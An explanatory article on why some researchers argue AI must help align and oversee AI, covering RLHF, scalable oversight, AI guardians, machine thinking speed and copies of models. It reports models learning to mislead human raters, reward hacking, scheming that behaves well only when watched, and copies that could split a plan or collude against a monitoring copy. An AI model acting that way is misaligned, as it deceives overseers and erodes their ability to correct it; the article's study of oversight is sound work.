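# Why some AI safety researchers think aligning advanced AI must be left to other AI

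## The argument and its terms

Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Choosing what to intend is a separate matter. A developer who has decided that a system should follow the law still needs a way to make it do so. *Superalignment*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), describes that technical problem as the unsolved one for systems much more capable than people. Aschenbrenner had worked on it at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

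Some AI safety researchers hold that people cannot align advanced AI on their own. They argue that advanced systems will be numerous, much faster than their makers and perhaps more capable, so other AI systems will have to do much of the aligning. This is awkward because people would be relying on AI systems to find out whether AI systems are reliable. Aschenbrenner, who favours a version of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that muddling through in this way is "in some sense a terrible plan" but may be the only one available.

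### Models, copies and agents

The argument mostly concerns language models and the software around them. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers train a model. They run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter second stage, post-training, prepares the model for use.

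Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Tokens per second is therefore a convenient measure of a model's speed.

A copy is one running instance of a model, and all copies of a model have the same weights. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report, but once the weights exist, another copy needs only the chips to run it. A company can start a thousand copies of a trained model in an afternoon, whereas human experts, such as surgeons, each have to be trained from the beginning.

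An agent is an AI system that can plan and act in the world with limited human oversight. It usually consists of a model plus software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may send an email or change a database before anyone reads its log.

### How people's ratings train a model

Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that human raters prefer. The model answers a prompt, often several times, and raters mark the answers good or bad or pick the better of two. Usually a second model then learns to predict the ratings, so that people do not have to rate every answer. An algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Aschenbrenner credits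 RLHF with the success of ChatGPT. He says that models before RLHF had plenty of ability but tended to respond to requests with something like garbled text from the internet.

The reward in this cycle depends directly on what a rater thinks of an answer, not on whether the answer is true. If the rater cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, both earn the same reward, and the training strengthens whatever makes answers look sound.

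In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made models better at convincing human raters but no better at the tasks. They used a standard RLHF procedure, with no intention of training a misleading model, and gave people roughly three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The tasks came from QuALITY, a question-answering test, and APPS, a programming test. The raters' false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted a wrong answer as right, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The experiment shows how RLHF goes wrong when raters are short of time, but it leaves open how the same raters would have done with much more time.

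Those models engaged in a form of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture. Scheming is a more serious possibility, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, for instance by behaving well only while people are watching. A model can hack its reward without a hidden objective, simply because its training happened to reward doing so.

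Developers can train models with fewer human raters by having an AI system supply the feedback, or by using an automatic checker to test whether a proof or a program gives the right result. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same weakness in all of these methods, because each trains the model against a proxy that only approximates what people want. A checker can establish that a program passes its tests, but it is much harder to write one for "do not deceive the customer", and somebody has to judge whether the checker measures the right thing.

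### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument for leaving alignment to AI comes to six steps.

1. AI systems will work much faster than people.
2. Developers can run a model as thousands of copies and give the copies a common aim.
3. AI systems may also become more capable than people.
4. People therefore cannot check the work of these systems directly.
5. Something must check it.
6. Only other AI systems can keep up.

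Premises 1 and 2 concern speed and number. Premise 3 concerns the capability gap, which is how far a system exceeds its overseer in ability. An overseer is whoever judges the system's work and can correct it. Writers can argue for premise 4 from speed and number or from the capability gap, but they often don't separate the two arguments. Aschenbrenner combines them in his best-known example, in which a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater asked whether the code contains a security backdoor would have no idea, so RLHF would have nothing to reinforce or penalise.

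The program in that example is hard to check both because it is long and because people may not understand it. If its million lines were in an ordinary language, one reader spending five seconds on each would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. That is slow and expensive, but 35 readers could finish in a week, leaving aside the trouble of dividing the work. If the program were only fifty lines long but used ideas that no person understands, more readers and more time might not help at all. Aschenbrenner compares people overseeing vastly superhuman systems to first graders supervising people with several doctorates, and a longer deadline would not give the first graders the knowledge they lack.

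The premises fail in different ways. The one about speed and number weakens by degrees if developers hire more checkers, inspect a sample instead of the whole, or make the machine wait. Each of these measures has drawbacks, which are themselves an objection. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study of AI agents, calls heavy reliance on human oversight impractical and adds that it defeats the purpose of having agents. An agent that stops for approval at every step saves little time. This explains why people will not want to check everything, but it does not show that they cannot.

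The argument from the capability gap can fail because people may still be able to judge work they could not produce. Aschenbrenner notes that a paper that takes him months or years to write takes a reader only a couple of hours to assess, perhaps longer if the reader has to catch fraud. He does not expect this advantage to get people very far. GPT-2 and even GPT-3, he says, could not reliably have detected bad behaviour by GPT-4, though they too would have had the easier job of judging. How much of the gap this advantage closes is an empirical question that cannot be settled from premise 3 alone.

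The same division applies to premise 6, which is much easier to defend when the problem is speed and number than when it is a capability gap. An AI overseer with no better judgement than a person could still read the million lines overnight, and a thousand copies of it could watch a thousand agents. But if the system under review is more capable than people, an overseer with human judgement will miss what people miss, and an overseer as able as the system is another system whose work people cannot check. Aschenbrenner expects AI assistance to help a lot with the "quantitatively" superhuman part of the problem, such as very long programs. He is less hopeful about the "qualitatively" superhuman part, which he likens to a model inventing quantum physics when its overseers know only Newtonian physics.

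### Wiener's version

The argument from speed long predates language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made it in a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that machines can escape human control without surpassing human intelligence, because they act faster than people. People may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter. His example was a driver who sees a wall but hits it before reaching the brake.

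Wiener argued that the slow party may have all the power it needs to stop the machine and still not know that it should. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its position. His industrial example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until the owner, bankrupted by unsaleable bottles, learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory is clever or even especially fast, but the information reaches the owner only after the damage is done.

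Wiener also expected a capability gap. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he thought a machine could not be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, just as the educated Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman could not be. But he kept this separate from the argument about speed, which does not require a machine more capable than people. Later writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave figures for the difference in speed.

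Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance, and did not propose a second machine to watch the first. Where people cannot interfere once a machine has started, he wrote, they must be certain beforehand that they have given it the aim they want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. This challenges premise 5, because a machine that certainly had the right purpose would need little watching. But that certainty is hard to get. With RLHF, developers give a model its purpose through raters' judgements, and if the raters cannot judge the work, they cannot be sure of the purpose either.

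### Three conclusions

The writers who turned to AI for the checking have drawn three conclusions. The first is that AI must help people judge. The second is that AI must do the research that solves alignment. The third, and most radical, is that AI must replace people as the standing overseer, which watches from day to day and steps in when something goes wrong. A person can accept any of these and reject the others, though people often treat them as one.

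Holden Karnofsky argues in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* that AI might help people judge other AI systems. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, and others want to flatter or rob the child. Under what Karnofsky calls AI checks and balances, the child has the candidates criticise one another, then needs to verify only some basic facts before making the decision. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods like this, which let a weaker overseer judge a stronger system, usually with AI help. Aschenbrenner gives a simpler example, in which an assistant reports that line 394,894 of a million lines of code looks suspicious, and a person checks that line. This saves a lot of time, but the person has to trust that the assistant was right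 to pass over the other 999,999 lines.

OpenAI turned the second conclusion into a company programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced a new team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve the core technical problems. It argues from the capability gap and hardly mentions speed. Current techniques depend on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast scale, and have it work on aligning superintelligence. It also planned to use AI help with judging to produce training signals for that first researcher where human evaluation is difficult. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year, but Leike and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have continued to argue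 for automated research.

The six premises do not imply this conclusion. They concern who checks the work of AI systems, and someone could accept all six and still expect human scientists to work out how to do the checking. The case for automated research needs a further premise, that human scientists will be too slow or not able enough to solve the problem themselves. Aschenbrenner argues for both. He thinks that once AI systems take over AI research, they could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in perhaps less than a year, and that methods like RLHF would go from working well to failing completely in that time. Human researchers would have months to do what normally takes many years. He also thinks vastly superhuman systems would be too far beyond people's abilities for people to align them directly. He proposes aligning systems that are only somewhat superhuman, then setting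 millions of copies of them to work on the rest of the problem. If progress is slower than he expects, the argument from lack of time becomes much weaker, but the argument from ability does not depend on the speed of progress.

Someone who holds the third conclusion is harder to find. The most likely candidates are Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their paper *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) proposes dividing AI into operational programs, which drive cars or decide on loans, and oversight programs, which it names AI Guardians. It argues that operational programs keep learning after release, so a test before release cannot certify them permanently, and that their decisions are too opaque for people to trace. These reasons have little to do with superhuman ability. If a court wants to know whether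 a bank's loan program discriminates by race because a programmer told it to or because it found the pattern in its data, no expert witness can tell by examining the program, but another AI program might be able to. One kind of guardian would run in every self-driving car and check that the car does not learn to break the speed limit from the human drivers around it. It would do this without tiring, even with no passenger aboard.

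That is standing oversight by a machine with no person present, but the Etzionis do not propose replacing people. *Keeping AI Legal* refers to human agents who need "the assistance" of oversight programs, and it concludes that people "may have little choice but to draw on AI to check AI". *Law Informs Code* (2022) cites this conclusion as a proposal for monitoring AI in use. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a companion article from the same year as *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis write that oversight must come from AI "at least in part", that people should have the ultimate say over both operational and oversight systems, and that every such system should have an off switch. Aschenbrenner takes a similar position. He wants AI systems to monitor other AI systems, possibly with as much computing power for the monitors as for the systems they watch, but he does not believe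 that AI can fully replace human decision-makers when the stakes are this high.

The Etzionis also deny that a guardian must be more intelligent than what it guards. They observe that a household circuit breaker is quite reliable, though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison works for a car that drifts over the speed limit, because the guardian has only one known quantity to monitor. It works less well for a scheming system, which, unlike electric current, looks for ways around its guardian. The Etzionis themselves require guardians capable enough that the systems they oversee cannot outwit them. Wiener's difficulty also applies to the off switch, because an owner who learns of trouble only through the guardians has to rely on their reports to know when to use it.

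## How fast machines think compared with people

Premise 1 is that AI systems will work much faster than people. Published figures for the difference cover the range from ten times to ten million times. The size matters because a supervisor who is ten times too slow can hire help or ask for more time, but neither would be enough if the gap were ten million times. The largest figures come from comparing hardware components, and the smallest from comparing how quickly people and models process text.

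Nick Bostrom gave the best-known of the large figures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reproduces as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 Hz, or 200 signals a second, and the rate of a modern microprocessor at about 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. He adds that axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, while processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. That is 2.5 million times faster.

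Bostrom argues that signal speed limits how large a system can be. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a small refrigerator, while an electronic system could be as large as a dwarf planet. He also argues that neurons' firing rates limit the brain's serial speed, which is how fast it completes steps that each depend on the one before. Anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred such steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once, but many useful algorithms do not divide up that way.

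### What a cycle and a spike accomplish

Bostrom's ten million would be a ratio of thinking speeds only if a processor cycle and a neural signal contributed equally to thinking, and each contributes very little. A neuron's signal, called a spike, is an electrical pulse that travels along the axon to junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that slightly raise or lower each receiving neuron's voltage. The receiving neuron adds up these changes from a thousand or more junctions and fires its own spike if the total passes a threshold. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of how fast people process information, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that one spike carries about 2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

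A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. At 1 GHz it lasts a nanosecond, long enough for a circuit to do one small piece of arithmetic if the numbers are already at hand. Usually the circuit must first fetch them from memory. On the A100, an Nvidia chip that many companies used for AI, fetching a number takes about 30 cycles from the nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next nearest.

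Neurons also fire far less often than their peak rate suggests. After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for 1 or 2 milliseconds, and for a few milliseconds more it needs an unusually strong stimulus. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* derives a maximum rate of between 250 and 1,000 Hz from these limits, but its best guess for the average is only 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. One reason for the low estimate is that recording equipment tends to miss the roughly 90% of neurons that rarely fire, which inflates measured averages about tenfold. Another is a 2003 estimate that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, uses only enough energy for each of its neurons to spike about 0.16 times a second. AI Impacts considers both arguments fairly weak. Zheng and Meister give a somewhat higher figure for the mammalian cortex, a few spikes a second.

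Dividing 2 GHz by one of these averages would give a ratio in the billions, which is even less useful than the ratio of ten million. A neuron that fires once every six seconds responds within milliseconds when its inputs add up to a spike, but they seldom do. Average firing rates measure how active neurons are, so Bostrom's limit of about a hundred steps a second is the better guide to the speed of a chain of thought.

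### Erdil's calculation

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected to comparing clock speeds with neurons' firing rates at all. Erdil worked at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Instead of using clock speeds, he timed matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. This operation combines the numbers passing through the model with a large grid of its weights.

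An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds to complete any matrix multiplication at all, which is more than 6,000 clock cycles. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical language model of the time had about 100 layers, and each layer involved at least two multiplications that had to happen one after the other. A model therefore had to get through about 200 multiplications in sequence to produce one token:

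$$200 \times 100\ \mu\text{s} = 20\ \text{ms per token}$$

A language model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on all the tokens before it. At 20 milliseconds per token, it produces 50 tokens a second. The same chips can work on many other requests during those 20 milliseconds, which raises throughput (the total work a system completes in a given time) but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

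Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense in which machine learning models today think faster than humans do". He supported this by comparing total computation. By one common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip. A leading model needed between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce a token, so a machine with the brain's computing power could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. By this measure, a person was doing far more computing than a model that produced 50 tokens a second.

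A commenter on the post pointed out that the comparison sets the amount of arithmetic a user can get out of a chip against a guess at what goes on inside the brain. This is a weakness because some other process might reach the same thoughts with much less computation. Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens a second is the stronger part of his case because it does not depend on any figure for the brain.

### Fifty tokens a second against a person

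A token is about 0.75 of an English word on average, so 50 tokens a second is about 37 words a second. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, or 4 a second. By Erdil's numbers, a model in 2024 therefore wrote about nine times as fast as a person could read. That is a large difference for someone trying to keep up, but it is small compared with a factor of ten million, and in that context Erdil's description of 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed is fair.

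A higher estimate of human reading speed would not change the comparison much. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second. If a word carries 5 bits, as they assume for typing, people read six to nine words a second, and the model is still four to seven times faster.

Reading speed is the right comparison for supervision, because the supervisor has to read what the model writes. For comparing how fast they think, writing speed makes more sense. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, so the model is about 19 times faster. Erdil got a similar ratio in his replies to comments on his post, where he assumed that a fast human writer produces one word a second and the model about 20. He compared this factor of 20 with the ten-billionfold lead that computers have in multiplying numbers.

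Evidence collected by Zheng and Meister suggests that people don't think much faster than they type. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a typist making ten keystrokes a second produces about 10 bits a second. A speaker narrating at a comfortable pace produces about 13 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise a cube that could have been in any of some 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements. That is 12 bits a second for perception and memory, with almost no movement. A champion at memorising shuffled packs of cards reached 18 bits a second. These tasks are narrow and leave out thinking that has no measurable answer, but they give little reason to expect that people could write ten times faster if their hands allowed it.

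Erdil's conclusion is therefore too strong if it concerns the rate at which people and models produce text. In the discussion, he agreed that AI systems can think faster than people and defended the narrower claim that any measure of thinking speed has to account for quality. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but he considered GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task. He argued that if quality didn't count, one would have to say that a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

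This is a fair point, but it brings capability into a question about speed. Another commenter proposed separating the two by comparing times only on tasks that both the person and the machine can complete, and thought language models were 10 to 100 times faster on those. Under this comparison, the ratio varies with the task, and the machine can even be slower. Erdil gave the example of chess programs in 1997, which could match top human players on an ordinary computer only if they had vastly more time per move than the humans. A future system that solves hard problems by searching through many possibilities might likewise be better than any person but slower.

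### Replies from the hardware side

Some readers of Erdil's post still thought clock speed was informative about future machines. One observed that his objection also applied to neurons, since neither a single spike nor a single clock cycle is a useful piece of thought. If so, the important number is how many sequential cycles a machine needs to reproduce what a neuron does in the time of one spike.

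Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, suggest a figure in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they suppose that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. A 1 GHz chip could then perform a million neuron-like steps a second, against 100 for a fast neuron:

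$$\frac{10^9 / 1{,}000}{100} = 10{,}000$$

They consider 1,000 steps a generous allowance for the passage of the spike. This leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, but would be surprised if it took many more than 1,000 steps. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement offers the 10,000 figure as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a prediction of when anyone will build such a machine.

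The calculation assumes a machine in which every neuron has its own circuits, all working at the same time. Today's AI chips have far fewer circuits than a model has weights, so they fetch the weights from memory and work through them in batches. An H100 chip, for example, has about 564,000 units that can multiply and add. In a comment under Erdil's post, an engineer who designs systems for running AI models estimated that giving each of the 175 billion weights he assumed for GPT-3.5 its own unit would take about 310,000 times as much silicon. He thought such a machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain.

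Another commenter doubted this, because a chip with enough units for a much larger model could cover two square kilometres, and light takes about three microseconds to travel one kilometre. The engineer replied that people would instead build many small chips, each with a fast clock, and connect them by optical links, although the delay between chips would still slow down each token. The engineer also conceded that the same silicon earns more when many slower jobs share it. The factor of 10,000 may be achievable, but nobody has an obvious reason to pay for it yet.

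Ordinary chips leave some room for improvement too. Erdil's 20 milliseconds assumed an operator who wants to use the hardware efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, 200 of them would take less than a millisecond, which would allow over 1,000 tokens a second. That ignores the time needed to fetch the weights and to pass results between chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, added both to a more detailed model. In its simpler form, the time per token is

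$$t_{\text{token}} = L \times k \times t_{\text{exchange}} + \max(t_{\text{memory}},\ t_{\text{arithmetic}})$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *k* is the number of times in each layer that the chips must stop to exchange partial results. The last term is a maximum because a chip can fetch weights and do arithmetic at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts. An operator who spreads the model over more chips shortens both, but the exchanges take longer as more chips take part. Beyond a certain number of chips the model gets slower however much the operator is willing to spend.

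Erdil calculated top speeds for several models, using the best number of H100 chips for each. They ranged from 106 tokens a second for GPT-4 on 460 chips to 215 for DeepSeek-V3 on 14. These figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps or replaces the drafted tokens so that the text has the same probabilities as if it had written the text alone. This can roughly double the speed.

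The 2025 model also shows why Bostrom's comparison of signal speeds matters little at present. Starting one exchange between H100s takes about 6.8 microseconds. Light could travel two kilometres in that time, and the chips that share a model usually sit much closer together than that. The delay comes mostly from setting up the exchange, so faster signals would hardly reduce it. Faster memory helps, but the speedup is smaller than the increase in bandwidth. Groq, which makes specialised AI chips, gives each chip up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but Erdil found that it ran models only two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based services.

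### Speeds in 2026

By 2026 specialised chips could run models much faster. In August OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, almost exactly Erdil's estimate from two and a half years earlier, though for a much more capable model. OpenAI's own figures of 750 and 14 are both maximums, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that the announcement does not explain how often requests reach the top speed.

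Ultrafast runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. Each processor therefore holds a lot of memory and computing power, so less data has to travel between chips. Independent testing supports the general level of speed. In May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat reported that this was nearly seven times faster than the next provider and more than 65 times faster than the slowest. The slowest provider therefore ran the model at about 15 tokens a second, which is only a few times faster than a person reads.

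Smaller models are also fast. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras* reports that OpenAI claimed more than 1,000 tokens a second for Codex-Spark but expected it to perform worse than the full-sized GPT-5.3-Codex. Erdil had described this trade-off between speed and quality. Other models reach a few hundred tokens a second. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's measurements as of June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex at 195, both near the top of its ranking of 87 models.

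The table converts some of these speeds to words per second, assuming 0.75 words per token, and compares them with a reader at 4 words per second and a typist at 2 words per second.

| Model and service | Tokens a second | Words a second | Multiple of a reader | Multiple of a typist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model in 2024, Erdil's estimate | 50 | 37 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard (implied by OpenAI's claim) | 54 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
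| Gemini 3.5 Flash (measured) | 222 | 167 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (OpenAI's stated maximum) | 750 | 560 | 140 | 280 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras (measured) | 981 | 740 | 180 | 370 |

The relevant ratios for an argument about supervising today's AI systems are those in the column for readers, which run from about 10 on a standard service to between 100 and 200 on the fastest hardware. An argument that uses the ratio of 10,000 depends on the claim that developers will build brain-like machines with dedicated circuits. The ratio of ten million does not measure the speed of any complete piece of thinking. The smaller ratios are enough to show that a person cannot read along as a model works, but not that a person or a group of people could never catch up.

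Tokens per second can still mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its index of general ability, but Astra used about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable about 78,000. At 54 tokens a second, Astra would finish a task in a little over eight minutes and Fable in about 24. Faster output also doesn't shorten the time spent processing the request or waiting for any outside tools.

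A model usually reads a request faster than it writes a reply, because it can process the tokens it is given in parallel but has to write one token at a time, as Erdil explains in his 2025 paper. This favours an AI overseer, whose job is mostly reading. It can read a long program it is checking much faster than another model of the same size could write it.

### How much faster models could get

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that current speeds are far below the limit. It starts from a test in which a Cerebras machine ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. To cut the time further, developers could train models to reason in fewer words, design programming languages that need fewer tokens, run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, or manufacture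 a chip with one model's weights permanently wired in. If all of these worked together, the essay suggests, the task might take 10 milliseconds. That would be 150 times faster, but the figure is a guess, because nobody has yet combined these methods, and some of them would probably lower the quality of the output.

The essay also explains why speed could matter even if models never became much more intelligent than people. In high-frequency trading, a firm that is a nanosecond faster can win most of the trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by seeing which shape its opponent is forming. Neither needs to be clever to win, because the slower side responds too late, like Wiener's driver, who hits the wall before reaching the brake.

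### Waiting for experiments

A machine that thinks 50 times faster than a person does not finish every job 50 times sooner, because many jobs include steps that faster thinking does not shorten. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and an AI researcher has to wait for a model to train. The engineer who proposed dedicated hardware for neural networks also expected the physical world to limit research and development at speed-ups far below a million.

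The standard formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *f* of the original time cannot be sped up and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

Suppose a project takes five days around the clock, four of them spent on reading, planning and writing code and one on running an experiment. The experiment is 20% of the job. If a model does the other work 50 times faster, the four days shrink to just under two hours, but the experiment still takes a day. The project finishes in about 1.08 days, so the whole job runs about 4.6 times faster:

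$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/50} \approx 4.6$$

More speed would add very little. Even if the model worked 10,000 times faster than a person, the project would still take at least a day, so it could never be more than five times faster overall. A model only ten times faster than a person would make the project 3.6 times faster. The length of the experiment matters more. If it took up 5% of the original time instead of 20%, a model 50 times faster than a person would make the whole project about 14.5 times faster.

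Running many copies of the model would help only if the experiments could run at the same time. A researcher who needs today's result to decide what to test tomorrow still has to wait for it.

However, the share of the job that cannot be sped up is not fixed. OpenAI says that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is shortening this cycle so that they can repeat it several times in a working day. This makes sense for experiments that mostly involve running a model and collecting its answers, because a faster model speeds up the experiment itself. A faster model would not shorten the weeks or months it takes to train a large model from scratch. OpenAI does not say how many experiments are of each kind, and the account comes from a company promoting a new service.

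People also cause delay. When OpenAI uses Ultrafast to investigate technical failures, the model reads logs and suggests checks, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026), engineers remain responsible for judgement and for deploying fixes. The formula treats their time the same way as experiment time. If the fixed day in the five-day project were spent on human review, that review would take up 20% of the schedule before the model sped up the other work and about 93% afterwards. A developer who wanted to finish sooner could then save little time except by cutting the review.

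## Copies of a model and whether they share one aim

Premise 2 is that developers can run thousands of copies of a model and give them a common aim. The number of copies follows fairly directly from what it costs to train and run a model. The common aim is more doubtful, because copies with identical weights often do different jobs for different people and sometimes work against each other.

A thousand copies of a model working separately write more than one human supervisor can read. If the copies also share an aim, they can divide up a plan so that no single log looks suspicious, and a copy assigned to watch the others may be helping them.

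### Bostrom's copy clan

AI Impacts reproduces a list of digital advantages from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three of them depend on copying: duplicability, memory sharing and goal coordination.

Duplicability is the ability of software to quickly fill available hardware with accurate copies of itself. Today's language models have this advantage in full, because a new copy needs only chips to run on and starts with everything the model learned in training.

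Bostrom illustrates memory sharing with a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He adds that this works only between minds that store their memories in a standard format, and he did not expect it of the first brain emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains). Copies of a language model share a format but make little use of it, because the model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. What a copy learns during a job is in its context, the text it is working from, and is lost when the job ends unless the copy or its software saves it. Copies therefore share memories much as people do, with one writing notes to a file and another reading them.

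Copies of a model can pool what they learn far faster than people can, because models read so quickly. Finnveden (2023) suggests in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* that an AI system could split into ten copies, have each pursue a different line of thought, and then read all ten results almost at once. At 10,000 tokens each, the results would take a person about five hours to read. A thousand copies would produce 10 million tokens, which is more than models generally accept at one time, so another copy would have to summarise them first and would lose some of the content. A developer can also train the model further on what its copies wrote, which puts the lessons into the weights but takes much longer than an hour.

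Premise 2 depends on the advantage of goal coordination. Bostrom observes that large human groups waste much of their effort because it is nearly impossible to make all their members want the same thing. A "copy clan", which he defines as "a group of identical or almost identical programs sharing a common goal", would avoid this problem. Since the definition assumes a common goal, Bostrom's account covers what copies could do if they shared one, and leaves open whether a thousand copies of a language model would.

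### How many copies a cluster can run

A company that has just trained a leading model already has a very large cluster of chips, and it can use the same chips to run the model. Two rules of thumb give the number of copies. Running a model with *N* weights takes about 2*N* operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6*N* per token. The model first processes the token as it would in ordinary use, for 2*N*, and the training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which costs about twice as much. If the developer trains the model on *D* tokens, the number of tokens that the same cluster could write in the same time is

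$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

A larger model takes more compute to run, but training it also took a larger cluster or a longer time, so the model's size cancels out.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. In another 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster could write 45 trillion tokens, which is 5.8 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, the typical speed from the previous section, the number of copies is

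$$\frac{3 \times 15 \times 10^{12}}{7.776 \times 10^{6} \times 50} \approx 116{,}000$$

With a fixed number of chips, running each copy faster means running fewer copies. A total of 5.8 million tokens a second would be enough for only about 7,700 copies if each ran at 750 tokens a second, the top speed that OpenAI claims for its Ultrafast service. In practice there would probably be fewer, because running each copy faster usually wastes some of the chips' capacity. Anyone making an argument about supervision therefore cannot combine the highest figures for speed and number of copies without also assuming more chips.

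The estimate leaves out a lot. Chips do less useful arithmetic when a model generates text than when it trains, because they spend more time fetching weights. Operators reduce this waste by using each fetch for many copies. But each copy needs memory for its own context, which limits how many can share a chip.

Agents also tend to read far more than they write, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. An agent that reads nine tokens for every one it writes therefore does about ten times as much arithmetic as the writing alone would take, although operators can avoid some of this by storing their results for text the model has already read. Corrections like these could easily reduce the figure of 116,000 to tens of thousands.

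Other omissions make the estimate too low. Post-training takes computing power beyond the 6*ND* of the first stage, so the developer's cluster is probably larger than the formula assumes. Finnveden mentions that developers can run a finished model with less precise arithmetic than they needed to train it, or train a smaller model to imitate it. A large company also owns other clusters, though it will soon want the training cluster back to train the next model.

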